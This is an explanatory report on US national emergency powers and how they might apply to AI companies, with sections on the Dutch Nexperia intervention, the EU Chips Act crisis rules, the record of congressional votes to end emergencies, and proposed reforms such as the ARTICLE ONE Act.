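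The NEA does not require the president to show that the statutes he names relate to the emergency. In October 2017 Trump relied on the emergency over the September 2001 terrorist attacks to let the Air Force recall retired pilots. The Brennan Center notes that he was addressing a chronic pilot shortage. He amended a 2001 order to add two statutes on retired officers, which required no new declaration.

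One argument for this flexibility is that nobody knows in the first days of a crisis which powers the government will need, and a strict test of relevance would invite lawsuits at the worst time. That argument is much weaker 16 years later, when Congress has had ample time to pass a law on pilots.

Some statutes, including IEEPA, set their own test of whether a power is relevant to the emergency. The military construction power, for example, requires an emergency that calls for the use of the armed forces, and the projects must be necessary to support that use. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents had activated this power three times by 2021, most recently for Trump's border wall. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the law did not authorize the wall projects, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside after President Joe Biden stopped construction.

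Courts have been more willing to enforce a statute's limits than to decide whether an emergency is real. As Goitein recounts, Biden tried in 2022 to forgive student debt under an emergency power tied to the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Supreme Court ruled that the power allowed only smaller changes to loan terms. An AI company challenging an emergency order would do better to argue that the order exceeds the statute than that the emergency is a pretext.

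The reserve call-up statute does not require that reservists' work relate to the declared emergency. Trump could therefore add the statute to the energy emergency by executive order and call up reservists with AI skills, even if they would do no work on energy.

### The emergencies nearest to AI

When the Brennan Center revised its guide in September 2019, 34 of the 62 emergencies declared under the NEA were still in effect. Goitein counts 11 new declarations in Biden's four years and nine in the first eight months of Trump's second term. Six emergencies are especially relevant to AI, and none of them appears to have ended by early December 2026.

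| Emergency | Declared | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | August 2001 | IEEPA controls on exports that ordinary export law does not cover |
| Terrorist attacks | September 2001 | Calling up reservists and retired officers who work for AI companies |
| Cyberattacks from abroad | April 2015 | Closing foreign hackers' cloud accounts, or checking customers' identities |
| Foreign communications and computing technology | May 2019 | Keeping an adversary's models or cloud services out of the United States |
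| Investment in sensitive Chinese technology | August 2023 | Restricting American money for Chinese AI and chips |
| Energy | January 2025 | Waiving limits on government financing for power plants that supply data centers |

A president could probably use one of these emergencies for most orders against foreign customers or suppliers without declaring a new one over AI. An order about a purely American model would be harder, because four of the six emergencies rest mainly on IEEPA, which requires a foreign interest in the property, and the other two have so far been used for military staffing, construction and energy.

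### Whether any declared emergency names AI

In the order declaring the August 2023 emergency, Biden listed AI among the sensitive technologies that China was developing for its military and intelligence services. He identified China's progress as the threat, so the order would not support action against a dangerous model made in the United States by an American company with no foreign ties.

No president appears to have declared an emergency over AI itself, and no draft declaration appears to have been published. The closest thing to a proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's December 2026 speech. In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force," but no published document creating the force appears to declare an emergency or cite an emergency statute.

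Declaring an emergency over AI would not by itself let Trump stop an American developer from training a model in its own data center, because none of the powers on the Brennan Center's list clearly covers such an order.

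## The Dutch emergency order over the chipmaker Nexperia

Many American emergency powers have never been used on a chip company, so how they would work in practice is partly guesswork. The Netherlands, however, has used an emergency power on one. On September 30, 2025, its minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to stop the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia from moving its assets and technology without his consent. He suspended the order 50 days later. By then a Dutch court had taken control of the company from its owner, China had restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and some manufacturers had stopped production for lack of them.

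Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple "legacy" chips for cars, consumer electronics and telecommunications equipment, not the accelerators used for AI. It was once part of the Dutch electronics company Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019. Nexperia's European and Asian operations cannot run without each other, because the company makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test them.

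### What the Goods Availability Act allows

The law is the Goods Availability Act (*Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had invoked it since it came into force in 1952. A minister can invoke it without first declaring an emergency.

The original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), let any minister issue an order that he judged necessary to keep goods available in a war, a threat of war or related exceptional circumstances. The current wording is looser and lets a minister act in preparation for "emergency situations." As enacted, the law allowed four kinds of order to whoever owned or held the goods:

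- Make no changes to the goods, their condition, their location or their use without the minister's written permission.
- Make changes that the minister specifies, or let the government make them.
- Do not consume or process the goods without permission.
- Maintain the goods properly.

Under the Dutch law, "goods" included land, buildings and intangible property, so an order could cover patents and technical knowledge. An order could probably also cover model weights, which are hard to classify under the American Defense Production Act. It could require compliance abroad, and it bound later owners. But the law mainly served to freeze or alter property, whereas an American rated order makes a company serve a particular customer first.

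The 1952 act required the state to compensate holders for damage caused by an order. Special commissions settled disputes over the amount. If a company disobeyed, the minister could have the work done at the company's expense and with its equipment, and the company's staff had to help. Deliberate violations carried up to two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders. The act set no time limit on orders and did not require the minister to tell parliament about them.

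### Why the minister acted and what he took

Karremans's official timeline, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025), dates the first warnings to September 18. The ministry heard that money, technology and intellectual property were moving improperly to a foreign company outside the Nexperia group that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controlled and mostly owned. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on September 25 and issued the order five days later, after contacting the prime minister and several other ministers.

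Because the chips were still available, three members of parliament asked which emergency justified the order (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Karremans answered that a serious threat to Dutch economic security could count as an emergency. In his reading, an emergency had to be conceivable, but the government did not have to identify a specific one in advance. He argued that if European production disappeared, Europe would depend entirely on other countries for these chips and would suffer badly when supply chains failed, as they had during the Covid-19 pandemic.

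The words "in preparation for" support his reading, since a minister who had to wait for a shortage could not prepare for one. But that reading leaves few limits on the power, because almost any large supplier's departure could conceivably lead to an emergency.

The order prohibited changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for up to a year. *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reported that the company needed government consent to relocate parts of the business, dismiss executives or make other major strategic decisions. Ordinary production could continue.

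News accounts, including The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, said the government had effectively seized control of the company. Karremans rejected that description in a November 19 letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He compared the state's role to that of a supervisor who could block harmful decisions. He was right about ownership, because the order left Wingtech its shares and Zhang his job. But Nexperia lost a good deal of control because it needed the minister's permission for every major decision.

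The timing also raised suspicions of American pressure. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, the United States' list of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. Around the time of the Dutch order, a new American rule extended those restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. Karremans said no country had instructed him to act and he had consulted none beforehand. He told the United States and China about the order almost immediately after issuing it. American pressure may explain why Nexperia's ownership had become urgent, but it does not show that the transfers were invented.

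### What the court did separately

On October 1, the day after the order, several Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to investigate the company. The court provisionally suspended Zhang on October 1, according to the minister's written answers, or October 2, according to the minister's timeline. After a hearing, it kept him suspended, appointed a non-executive director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The remaining share let Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

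The minister's order and the court's measures are easy to confuse because they came so close together.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister | Nexperia executives |
| Main question | Could goods become unavailable in an emergency? | Were there good reasons to doubt how the company was run? |
| Chief executive | Stayed in office | Suspended |
| Wingtech's shares | Unaffected | All but one placed under an administrator |
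| Major decisions | Needed the minister's consent | Passed to the remaining executives and the court's appointees |
| Position in late 2026 | Suspended since November 19, 2025 | Still in force |

According to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the minister's order "plays no role in this decision" by the court. But the state joined the case as an interested party to explain the order and the public interests at stake.

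The order's main effect was to prohibit transfers in the day or two before the court acted. It also gave the government a veto that did not depend on the judges' later decisions. But the court removed Zhang and took away Wingtech's votes, so Wingtech did not regain control when the minister suspended his order in November.

This division also affects who pays for Wingtech's losses. The 1952 act provides compensation for damage caused by an order, but the Nexperia order was in effect for only 50 days. Most of the losses seem to come from the court's measures, which the act does not cover.

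### China's export block and the halted factories

On October 4, China told the Netherlands that an export control aimed specifically at Nexperia would take effect that day. Nexperia's Chinese sites now needed a license to deliver chips to customers. Uncertainty and long waits for licenses soon caused shortages. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers.

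The order was meant to let all exports continue, but the Dutch minister could not make Chinese officials grant licenses. China's export restrictions followed both the minister's order and the court's first suspension of Zhang, so the public record does not show which provoked them. Karremans would not say whether he had expected the restrictions and told members only that he had considered possible consequences.

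The block began to ease after President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in late October. On November 1, the White House announced an arrangement to resume exports. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after China appeared to be granting permission to European and other companies. The Government of the Netherlands called the suspension "a constructive step" in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans added that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had led to the order, and that the court's measures gave him further confidence. The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

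The minister issued the order to protect chip supplies, but they failed soon afterward. He argues that the order was needed to prevent a permanent loss of European production, which would have been worse than a shortage lasting weeks. He may be right, but the public cannot check because the government has refused to publish the legal advice and internal documents behind the decision.

### What parliament was told and when

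Parliament learned of the order from the news. Karremans had kept it confidential because it concerned sensitive business information, and he issued a public statement on October 12 only after others had revealed it. His first letter to parliament about the order, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), came on October 14, two weeks after the order and ten days after China imposed its export control.

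Karremans sent the fuller letter on November 19, the day he suspended the order. Members received a confidential briefing on November 27 and the timeline on December 2, and debated the case on December 4. The cabinet was a caretaker government, and the order came during an election campaign. Karremans said he had told few people because each additional person who knew increased the chance that the threatened transfers would happen. This is a good reason for secrecy before September 30, but a less convincing one after October 4, when China already knew about the order and had responded to it.

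In the December debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, even critics accepted that the minister had grounds to intervene. Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt said the minister should have involved other European governments, whose carmakers bore much of the cost. He added that American officials had warned the minister in June that Zhang had no future at Nexperia. Pieter Grinwis of the Christian Union asked why the minister had kept the order in place for weeks after the court suspended Zhang. The minister's best answer is probably that the court's measures were provisional and that judges could have lifted them without considering Europe's chip supply.

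### The fight for control in 2026

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found indications that he had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions," and that Nexperia had stopped honoring agreements with the economic ministry. Wingtech had told the court that the government's intervention surprised it, and its lawyers described Zhang as a successful businessman guiding the company through geopolitical trouble. After the ruling, Wingtech complained that the court had failed to restore its rights as a shareholder, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber’s latest ruling*, 2026).

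In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its management in the Chinese city of Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August, Wingtech announced that the court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan in assets (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese arm in the Netherlands, estimating its damages at $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

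On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total. A company that violated one obligation continuously would reach its cap in 20 days.

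The court also let its appointees ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the appointees had proposed leaving it with the Chinese businesses and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls "expropriation." The appointees deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

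The minister's order would have reached its one-year maximum at the end of September 2026, but the company is still divided. The court's appointees say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, so Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and at outside manufacturers. Its revenue grew again in the third quarter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026). The Dutch intervention may have kept the European factories but lost the integrated supply chain that made them useful to customers.

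### The European Union's Chips Act

The European Union already had a law written for chip shortages. Its Chips Act, in force since September 2023, includes a crisis stage with more checks than the Dutch law:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must find serious evidence of a significant chip shortage. The shortage must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products used by critical sectors, such as energy, health and defense.
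2. The Commission consults a board of member states' representatives and may then propose activating the crisis stage.
3. The Council, made up of national ministers, decides by qualified majority. It sets an end date no more than 12 months away and can later extend it.

During the crisis stage, the Commission may issue a **priority-rated order**, which requires a chipmaker to accept an order for crisis-relevant products and fill it ahead of its other obligations. This resembles an American rated order but applies to fewer companies, mainly factories that have sought a special status under the act and companies that agreed they could receive such orders in return for public support. The Commission can also issue one to a chipmaker in the EU that is subject to another country's priority order, if the foreign order would seriously affect Europe's critical sectors.

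The Commission must hear the company before issuing the order. It may not issue the order if the company lacks the capacity to fill it or if filling it would impose an unreasonable economic burden. The buyer compensates the company by paying a fair and reasonable price. The company is not liable for breaking other contracts to the extent necessary to comply with the order. If it deliberately refuses to comply, it faces daily penalties based on its turnover.

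The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage, even during the Nexperia shortage. The Commission has been working on a revision of the act, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the 2023 crisis rules still apply.

Those rules would have done little for Nexperia's customers. The European factories were still making wafers, and the blocked deliveries were in China, where the Commission cannot enforce an order. Germany had excluded Nexperia from some subsidy programs, so the company may not have accepted the conditions that would expose it to priority-rated orders. The Chips Act also gives the Commission no power to stop an owner from moving technology abroad, which was the minister's original concern. A Council vote would have given other governments the say that Dassen wanted, but it would also have warned Nexperia's owner in advance.

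## Whether Congress has ever ended a national emergency

Congress has ended a national emergency only once since the National Emergencies Act (NEA) became law in 1976. In April 2023, it ended the Covid-19 emergency with a joint resolution that President Joe Biden signed. It has never ended an emergency over a president's veto. The president can declare a national emergency alone, and Congress votes only if members want to end it. The European Union's Chips Act, by contrast, requires ministers to vote before emergency powers begin.

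Congress sometimes ended emergencies by ordinary law before 1976. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 1921 law that ended President Woodrow Wilson's 1917 shipping emergency along with other wartime measures.

### Why it takes two-thirds of both houses

Under the original NEA, a majority of each house could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president could not veto. After *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made that method unconstitutional, Congress replaced it in 1985 with a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or, if he vetoes it, a two-thirds vote in each house.

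Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought it would make little practical difference. He argued that if Congress and the president disagreed, they would reach the same "impasse" with either kind of resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). That was true after *Chadha* made the concurrent resolution useless. But when Congress passed the law in 1976, it expected that majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement.

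The table shows the votes needed if every member takes part.

| | To pass a termination resolution | To override a veto | To sustain a veto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| House | 218 of 435 | 290 | 146 |
| Senate | 51 of 100 | 67 | 34 |

A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress wants to end it.

The war with Iran has shown that a concurrent resolution now achieves little. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, on which Congress modeled the NEA's procedures, still lets both houses order troops home by concurrent resolution. Both houses passed such a measure in 2026, but the Trump administration ignored it as not legally binding, according to *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026). In November the Senate rejected another one by 48 to 51. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported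 an earlier effort, voted against it and told CBS News that it was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

### The fast-track timetable

Most bills die because a committee or a chamber's leaders never take them up. The NEA tries to prevent this with deadlines:

1. A committee has 15 calendar days to report the termination resolution.
2. The full chamber votes within three calendar days after that.
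3. The other chamber follows the same timetable.
4. If the two chambers pass different texts, negotiators have six days to agree on one, and both chambers then have six days to vote on it.

A resolution to end an emergency should take no more than 36 days if it passes both chambers unchanged. It needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. If a committee does nothing for 15 days, the Senate automatically takes the resolution away from it, and in the House any member may move to take it away. No timetable applies to overriding a veto.

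A House majority can set these deadlines aside. Fast-track procedures count as rules of each chamber, which is why the House prints the deadlines in its rules manual, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, and the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules.

Both parties have suspended the National Emergencies Act's procedures for resolutions to end an emergency. In February 2019 a Democratic House scheduled a vote on President Donald Trump's border emergency and, in the same measure, suspended the procedures for any later resolution on it. In June 2021 the House suspended them for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, to end the Covid-19 emergency. Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, so the House extended the suspension to all resolutions on that emergency.

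In 2025 the Republican House protected Trump's tariffs by adopting rules under which, for months at a time, no day counted as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergencies behind them. The 15 days therefore never ran out, and the resolutions' supporters could not force a vote.

### The duty to review every emergency

The NEA also requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency at least once every six months while it lasts. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that this would force Congress to face the problem regularly and take "the blame as well as the glory."

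The only early sign of compliance came from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which met in two consecutive six-month periods in 1979 and 1980 to review President Jimmy Carter's emergency over Iran. Each time, it decided that a resolution to end the emergency was not warranted. Its chairman, Frank Church, had led the special committee whose proposals shaped the NEA. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing ending an emergency again until 2005.

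Full compliance would take a good deal of time, since the 34 emergencies in effect in 2019 would have required 68 reviews a year in each house. Congress also faces no penalty for skipping the reviews. In *Beacon Products Corp. v. Reagan* (1987), companies hurt by the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind it had lapsed because Congress had skipped its review, but a federal appeals court disagreed.

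The Senate now seems to let senators force only one vote on an emergency in each six-month period, although the rule was meant to make Congress vote at least twice a year. The Senate had voted on the Covid-19 emergency in November 2022, so when a House resolution on the same emergency arrived the next February, it did not start the 15-day count until a new period began on March 13.

### The votes since 2019

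The Congressional Research Service counted 16 termination resolutions up to February 2025. The House or Senate took some action on 13 of them, and one became law. The table covers the main votes since 2019 and lists votes for ending the emergency first.

| Emergency | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, first resolution | 245–182, February 26, 2019 | 59–41, March 14, 2019 | Trump vetoed it; House override failed, 248–181 |
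| Border wall, second resolution | 236–174, September 27, 2019 | 54–41, September 25, 2019 | Trump vetoed it; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| Covid-19, first Senate resolution | No vote | 48–47, March 3, 2022 | Died in the House |
| Covid-19, second Senate resolution | No vote | 62–36, November 15, 2022 | Died in the House |
| Covid-19, House resolution | 229–197, February 1, 2023 | 68–23, March 29, 2023 | Biden signed it on April 10, 2023 |
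| Energy | No vote | 47–52, February 26, 2025 | Failed |
| Canada tariffs | 219–211, February 11, 2026 | 51–48, April 2, 2025; 50–46, October 29, 2025 | No single resolution passed both houses |
| Brazil tariffs | No vote | 52–48, October 28, 2025 | No House vote |
| Global tariffs | No vote | 49–49, April 30, 2025; 51–47, October 30, 2025 | No House vote |

Trump declared the border wall emergency on February 15, 2019, after Congress had given him far less money for a wall than he wanted. Twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats in voting to end it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him fell 38 short of the 286 needed, with 429 representatives voting. He also vetoed a second resolution, and the Senate override vote fell seven short of the 60 needed, with 89 senators voting. Under the 1976 procedure, the emergency would have ended on March 14, 2019, when the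 Senate passed the first resolution. Biden revoked it on January 20, 2021, his first day in office.

**Covid-19.** Democrats controlled the House in 2022 and did not take up either Senate resolution. Republicans took control in January 2023 and passed their own resolution within a month. The White House opposed it because Biden already planned to end the emergency on May 11, but he signed it, so Congress ended the emergency about a month early. The House vote was 55 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the resolution might well have failed if Biden had vetoed it.

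President George W. Bush arguably gave up more in 2005, without any vote. After Hurricane Katrina, he had declared an emergency that suspended a law on minimum pay for federal construction work in the affected areas. Representative George Miller introduced the first termination resolution under the NEA on October 20, and Bush revoked his proclamation on November 3, a day before the committee's deadline. Some Republicans had also objected to the suspension, so the resolution was not the only pressure on Bush. Still, this episode and the Covid-19 vote are the closest Congress has come to ending an emergency against a president's will.

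Members of Congress have shown much less interest in ending the emergencies behind foreign sanctions. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five of them, over Congo, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen. Each failed, with no more than 30 votes in favor and at least 381 against. These were the first resolutions to end emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

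**Energy.** The February 2025 resolution failed by a simple majority, so a veto never became an issue.

The Senate voted in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. House Speaker Mike Johnson kept a similar resolution by Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, from reaching the floor until the following February, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs*. On February 10, 2026, Republican leaders tried to block such votes again, this time until July 31. The block would have covered emergencies declared on four dates, including the Canadian and global tariff emergencies, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site. Three Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat the proposal by 217 to 214, according to The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump’s Tariff Power* (2026).

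The House passed Meeks's resolution the next day. Free Malaysia Today's *US House backs bid to end Canadian tariffs in rare rebuke* (2026) reports that six Republicans voted for it and one Democrat against. Trump had warned that any Republican who opposed the tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences come election time." The resolution fell 68 votes short of two-thirds of the 430 members voting.

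The resolution then went to the Senate Finance Committee (U.S. Congress, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, 2026). By then both houses had voted to end the same emergency, the Senate twice, but each had passed its own resolution, so Congress had sent nothing to the president. Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which removed most of the Senate's reason to act. The bill-tracking site Legilist showed no further action as of August. Another resolution, aimed at the global tariff emergency, also remained in committee (PolicySoup, *H.J. Res. 150 (119th)*).

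Neither house appears to have voted on another termination resolution between February and early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January 3, 2027, so House leaders are unlikely to keep suspending the deadlines for votes on ending Trump's emergencies. Democrats could probably pass a resolution to end the energy emergency without Republican votes, but they would almost certainly need some to override a veto.

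### Whether courts decide if an emergency exists

Opponents of the border wall also went to court. They could cite the president's own statement when he announced the emergency, "I didn't need to do this," but no court ruled that conditions at the border fell short of an emergency.

In a case brought by environmental groups, Judge Trevor McFadden in Washington held in April 2020 that whether an emergency existed was a political question, which courts leave to the elected branches. The NEA gives judges no definition of an emergency to apply. Judge David Briones in Texas had declared the proclamation unlawful in October 2019, but mainly because Trump was using it to spend more on the wall than Congress had allowed. An appeals court reversed him because the plaintiffs, El Paso County and a local rights group, had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue.

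The appeals court that ruled against the wall projects under the military construction statute had no need to judge the emergency itself.

The Congressional Research Service describes disputes over the legality of emergency powers as "judicially reviewable." This is true of how presidents use the powers, but is little help to someone who wants a court to find that no emergency exists. Courts review emergency actions more closely when Congress has given them wording to apply. In May 2025, the Court of International Trade ruled that the drug-related tariffs did not "deal with" the threat Trump had declared, as IEEPA requires. The D.C. Circuit likewise interpreted the wording of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act when it ruled on the Michigan coal plant.

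If a president declared an emergency over AI, a developer would have little chance of persuading a court that AI posed no emergency. The direct way to challenge the declaration would be a congressional resolution to end the emergency.

### Making emergencies expire unless Congress approves

The main reform proposal would require Congress to vote to continue a national emergency rather than to end one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. An approved emergency would last a year, and each renewal would need another resolution.

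Congress would also have to approve the individual powers the president had named. Members could amend the resolution only to add or remove powers from his list. They could, for example, approve an emergency over a cyberattack but refuse the power over radio stations that Section 706 of the Communications Act gives him. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of his term.

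Today 34 senators can keep an emergency going by sustaining a veto, whereas under the bill a majority of either house could end one by declining to approve it. The border wall emergency would very probably have expired on March 17, 2019, because both houses had just voted to end it. The 2025 energy emergency might well have survived, because the Senate voted to keep it and the president's party also controlled the House.

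Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the bill on August 20, 2026. An earlier version passed the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee in September 2024, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026). The new bill has gone to three committees (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10132 (119th)*). If Congress does not pass it before new members take office in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

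The idea has had support from both parties for years. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that a 2019 Senate version had 18 Republican cosponsors and passed its committee by voice vote. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on presidential power, cites supporters across the political spectrum in *The ARTICLE ONE Act*. The Brennan Center's *Bill Introduced in Congress to Limit Abuse of Emergency Powers* (2023) welcomed Roy and Cohen's first version as a check on presidential overreach.

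Two related bills would also require a vote of Congress to renew an emergency. Senator Rand Paul's REPUBLIC Act (U.S. Senate, 2024) would end an emergency after a year unless Congress enacted a resolution renewing it. The National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025, a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would set a similar yearly deadline.

### The objection about delay

Opponents of automatic expiry worry that a useful order could lapse during a disaster because members of Congress might be too scattered or deadlocked to renew it in time. This fear is reasonable, since Congress has recently let both government funding and the Defense Production Act (DPA) run out.

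Supporters can reply that the president would still act alone for the first 30 days, when speed matters most. If an attack or another emergency physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would not begin until it convened. The bill also gives committees only ten days to consider a resolution and limits debate, so opponents in the Senate could not delay a vote past the deadline. A resolution of approval could contain nothing else, so members could not hold up approval by attaching unrelated demands.

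The reply is convincing for sudden crises such as a cyberattack on the power grid. If a majority of Congress did not support emergency powers against such an attack within a month, the president would have failed badly to persuade it. The reply is less convincing about what happens when emergency powers lapse. The bill would terminate contracts made under emergency authorities, except for rights and duties that had already matured. A developer that had agreed to do urgent work under an emergency contract could lose the rest of the contract because of a vote about something else the president had done.

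### The exemption for IEEPA

The bill exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, so those would keep the present rules on renewal and termination. The 2019 Senate version had the same exemption, which the Federation of American Scientists called "a significant limitation."

Most emergencies in effect support sanctions. Without the exemption, the new rules would require Congress to approve dozens of these emergencies each year or let the sanctions lapse. Judging by the lopsided House votes of 2023, members would probably approve nearly all of them, but the process would take a lot of time.

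But it also excludes some of the emergencies that critics most dislike. Cohen argued for his bill by complaining that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in effect. He must have meant the Iran emergency, which relies on IEEPA and would be exempt. The emergency behind the 2025 global tariffs would very probably be exempt too.

If a president combined IEEPA with another emergency power in one declaration, the 30-day limit would apply. The bill would let him avoid that by declaring two emergencies, one for IEEPA and one for everything else.

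Existing emergencies outside the exemption would need Congress's approval at their next renewal. These include two of the six declared emergencies most relevant to AI, the ones over energy and the September 2001 attacks. The other four rest mainly on IEEPA, so a president could still renew them every year without a vote. The bill also would not affect rated orders under the DPA.
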